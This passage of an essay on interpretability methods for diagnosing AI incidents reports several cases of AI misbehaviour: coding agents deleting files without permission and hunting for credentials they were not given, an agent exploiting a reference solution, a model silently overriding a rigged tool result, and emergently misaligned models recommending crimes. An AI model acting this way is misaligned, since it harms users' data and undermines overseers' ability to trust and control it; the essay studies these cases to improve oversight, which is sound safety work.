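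Such a cause is realistic, since SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes a real incident to links of this kind. In another case, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". That statement is weak evidence of carelessness, because a model can produce a plausible apology without any record of what caused its action.

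### Why GPT-4o turned malicious

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when further training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they trained the model on wrong car-maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

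They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ran the model on 44 questions before and after the further training. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. They then selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these directions made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it "toxic persona".

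This is strong evidence that the ten features influence the behaviour. The other 990 candidates serve as a rough control, since pushing the model along them had less effect. But the method for choosing candidates partly determined the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked instead at the features whose activity had fallen most, and found helpful-assistant personas that also affected the behaviour. The first analysis suggests that the model took on a bad character, whereas the second suggests that it stopped acting as a helpful assistant.

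Both may be right. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found both changes in four other models. Steering single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Either list may miss the most important features, because a feature can change a lot without causing the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore selected features by their estimated effect on the output.

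"Toxic persona" is also too simple a diagnosis. Steering with it produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the misaligned models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it readily, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

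### Unexpected Russian and a wrong sum

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated this with two models. One describes an activation in words and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description, so the investigator supplies no list of concepts.

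In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in one prompt, the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" was not necessary for the switch. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

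That explanation is convincing, but retraining the model without those examples would test it more directly. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes such a test for another problem, in which the model OLMo 2 7B had begun complying with harmful requests it used to refuse. Removing the suspect training data and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the answer, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis with autoencoder features suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied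 on its own result.

An investigator who looked only at a "deception" probe's highest score in the transcript could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. But the descriptions need checking too, because they often include false details about the text the model has processed. Their broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several tokens.

### Destructive coding agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an investigation similar to the invented one. The company looked for real sessions in which its coding agent had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files. The team cut the transcripts just before the destructive action, reran the model from there and steered it with a set of directions they expected to be relevant.

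Steering with directions for positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering with directions for negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, or for "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. Without steering, the positive-emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless turns in similar transcripts.

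The rerun experiments make this evidence much stronger than a list of active features. The comparison without steering is harder to interpret because the model stopped to think in the harmless turns. "Peaceful" might therefore signal that the model is about to act without deliberating, whether or not the act is destructive. Comparing destructive actions with harmless ones taken without thinking would separate the effect of destructiveness from that of not deliberating.

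The names of the emotion directions are also uncertain. The team made the directions from stories about characters who feel those emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that the directions may track either something that works like an emotion or the situation, and that the published results fit both explanations. The two are harder to tell apart because the system card does not report results from its two main sets of tools together for the episodes most relevant to alignment.

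In a session where the agent searched for login credentials it had not been given, the team steered with a feature called "unsafe and risky code". Pushing away from the feature made the agent work by ordinary means. Despite the feature's name, pushing towards it also reduced the search, because the agent declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and its wrongness.

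| Diagnosis | Who chose the concepts | Contrast | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers, Wang and colleagues | An autoencoder learned them, and the team selected and named ten | The same model before further training | Steering in both directions |
| Language switching, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | A model wrote descriptions, and the team looked for languages in them | Mentions of other languages | A changed word in the prompt |
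| Destructive actions, Anthropic | The team chose a panel it expected to matter | Similar sessions in which the model stopped to think | Steering in both directions on reruns |

### Lessons that hold directly

A missing concept can mislead an investigator as badly with text as with pictures. Autoencoders and written descriptions reduce the problem, but someone still has to decide what to read. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which reflect syntax or particular words. Investigators have to filter these activations, and the filter, like a concept list, limits what they can find.

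A long list of concepts can help by accident. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a "feeling bored" probe unexpectedly picked out a session in which the agent had exploited a reference solution in the project's history. Without further evidence, though, "boredom" would have been a poor diagnosis.

The choice of contrast also matters as much for language models as for vision models, though good contrasts are easier to produce in text. An investigator can delete a deadline from a hundred requests more easily than she can remove the grass from a hundred horse photographs. Anthropic compared "The Assistant is writing code" with versions that added a training episode, a grade for correctness or a grade for style. Comparing these versions with each other can help show which addition matters.

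Closely matched prompts can still produce a poor direction. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic made a direction for "being tested" from prompts that described the same situation with and without a test. The direction was noisy and agreed only weakly with judgements based on descriptions of the activations.

Probe data that differs from the incident remains a problem. Probes trained on short prompts may fail on an agent's long sessions, much as the probes for harmful prompts failed on new datasets. Test cases can also be too easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow topic leaves strong traces in a model's activations, which simple tools can detect. Success on a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave may therefore be weak evidence that a method will work on one whose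 fault arose during ordinary training.

An incident's own transcript is the best place to test a hypothesis, but one transcript can't show which of its many properties matter. It is better to vary the probe data and see which findings remain. Wang and colleagues repeated their first selection step with the training examples instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so they are less likely to be a product of the original questions.

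### Lessons that change form

When diagnosing an incident, an investigator should compare how easily probes learn each of the rival causes, rather than how easily concepts are learned relative to classes. If the probe for "deadline" is nearly perfect and the one for "deception" barely works, the investigator should describe deception as untested rather than absent.

Ease of detection also depends on how much text the tool processes at once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a small model that answered a number puzzle incorrectly. When an autoencoder processed one token at a time, the strongest features concerned numbers, but when it processed an average over the whole answer, the strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

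In 77% of comparisons, a judge preferred the averaged features for describing a turn. But they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95%. They also can't show when a concept appeared, which was the crucial clue in the rigged calculator case. An investigator would benefit from using both.

TCAV's random pictures have two counterparts in diagnosing a language-model incident: ordinary sessions, which show how unusual a score is, and random directions, which show whether any push of the same size would change the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) requires a matched random control. It also finds the persona directions before creating any misaligned model, so that they can't simply describe the misbehaviour after the fact. Random directions may still be too weak a control, because many of them affect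 little that the model uses. Other features active in the same session would be a stricter test.

A long list of concepts produces false alarms in an incident too. While monitoring Mythos Preview during training, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. If an investigator applied that cut-off to 50 unrelated, independent concepts, the chance of at least one flag in a normal transcript would be about 39%. That rate is acceptable for monitoring, where a flag only leads to a closer look, and Anthropic's team grouped and reviewed the flagged transcripts, but such a flag would be far too weak as evidence for a cause.

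The number of incidents also limits significance tests. With one incident and 19 comparable ordinary sessions, the incident would have the highest score 5% of the time by chance, so no ranking of those sessions can give a *p* below 0.05. Reruns do not remove this limit, because they can give a precise rate for one transcript but do not add incidents, just as new random images do not make a TCAV test more representative of stripes.

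The strength of an intervention can change its effect in ways a TCAV score does not capture. Anthropic found that, in some settings, moderate steering towards a misconduct feature increased misconduct, while stronger steering suppressed it. Testing several strengths in both directions takes more computation than calculating a derivative, but it can reveal such reversals.

### Lessons that do not carry over

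Network dissection's overlap score has no close equivalent for language models, because people can outline a lamp in an image but can't mark out the "carelessness" in a session in the same way. Marking the relevant tokens and calculating their overlap with a feature's activity might work for names or dates, but people would disagree about where a plan to deceive begins. The ceilings on IoU and the 0.04 cut-off are therefore of little use here. A concept's position in the session still matters, because a concept that appears only after the model has committed to an act is unlikely to have caused it.

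Labelled data is also much less scarce, because an engineer can ask a language model for thousands of labelled texts. Automatic labels can be good. In a check by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with their automatic grader 97% of the time on whether the model appeared to know it was being tested.

Labels are now plentiful, but they can still be unsuitable. A thousand stories written by the same model may share a style that the probe learns, and a judge can apply a bad definition very consistently. Realistic examples are still in short supply because real incidents are scarce.

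### What a diagnosis should report

Another team can test a diagnosis only if it can change one choice at a time. The report would need to include:

- **The incident.** This means the definition of the misbehaviour, the transcripts, the rule for selecting them, and the exact version of the model with its settings, instructions and tools.
- **Every concept tested,** including those that showed nothing. For an autoencoder, the team also needs its training text, size, layer and random seed, and the rule that reduced its features to a short list.
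- **The example texts and counterexamples** for each concept, with the prompts used to generate them. If a judge model removed any, the report should include its instructions and the rejected texts.
- **The accuracy of each probe** on sessions like the incident, and its scores on ordinary sessions. Scores over the course of the transcript are more useful than one maximum.
- **The interventions,** with the number of reruns, the rate of misbehaviour without any change, every strength tested and the results for control directions. The rate of incoherent answers matters too, since a model that produces nonsense will also delete fewer files.
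- **The explanations outside the model** that the investigators considered, such as a faulty tool or a misleading file listing, and how they tested them.
- **The strongest rival explanation,** with the result that would have favoured it.

Ana could then rerun Ben's analysis with her counterexamples, and a third team could add "misread the folder" to both lists. Investigators will sometimes be unable to publish the transcript because of customer data or security. In that case, they could replace the private details and check that the altered version still leads to the deletion at about the same rate.
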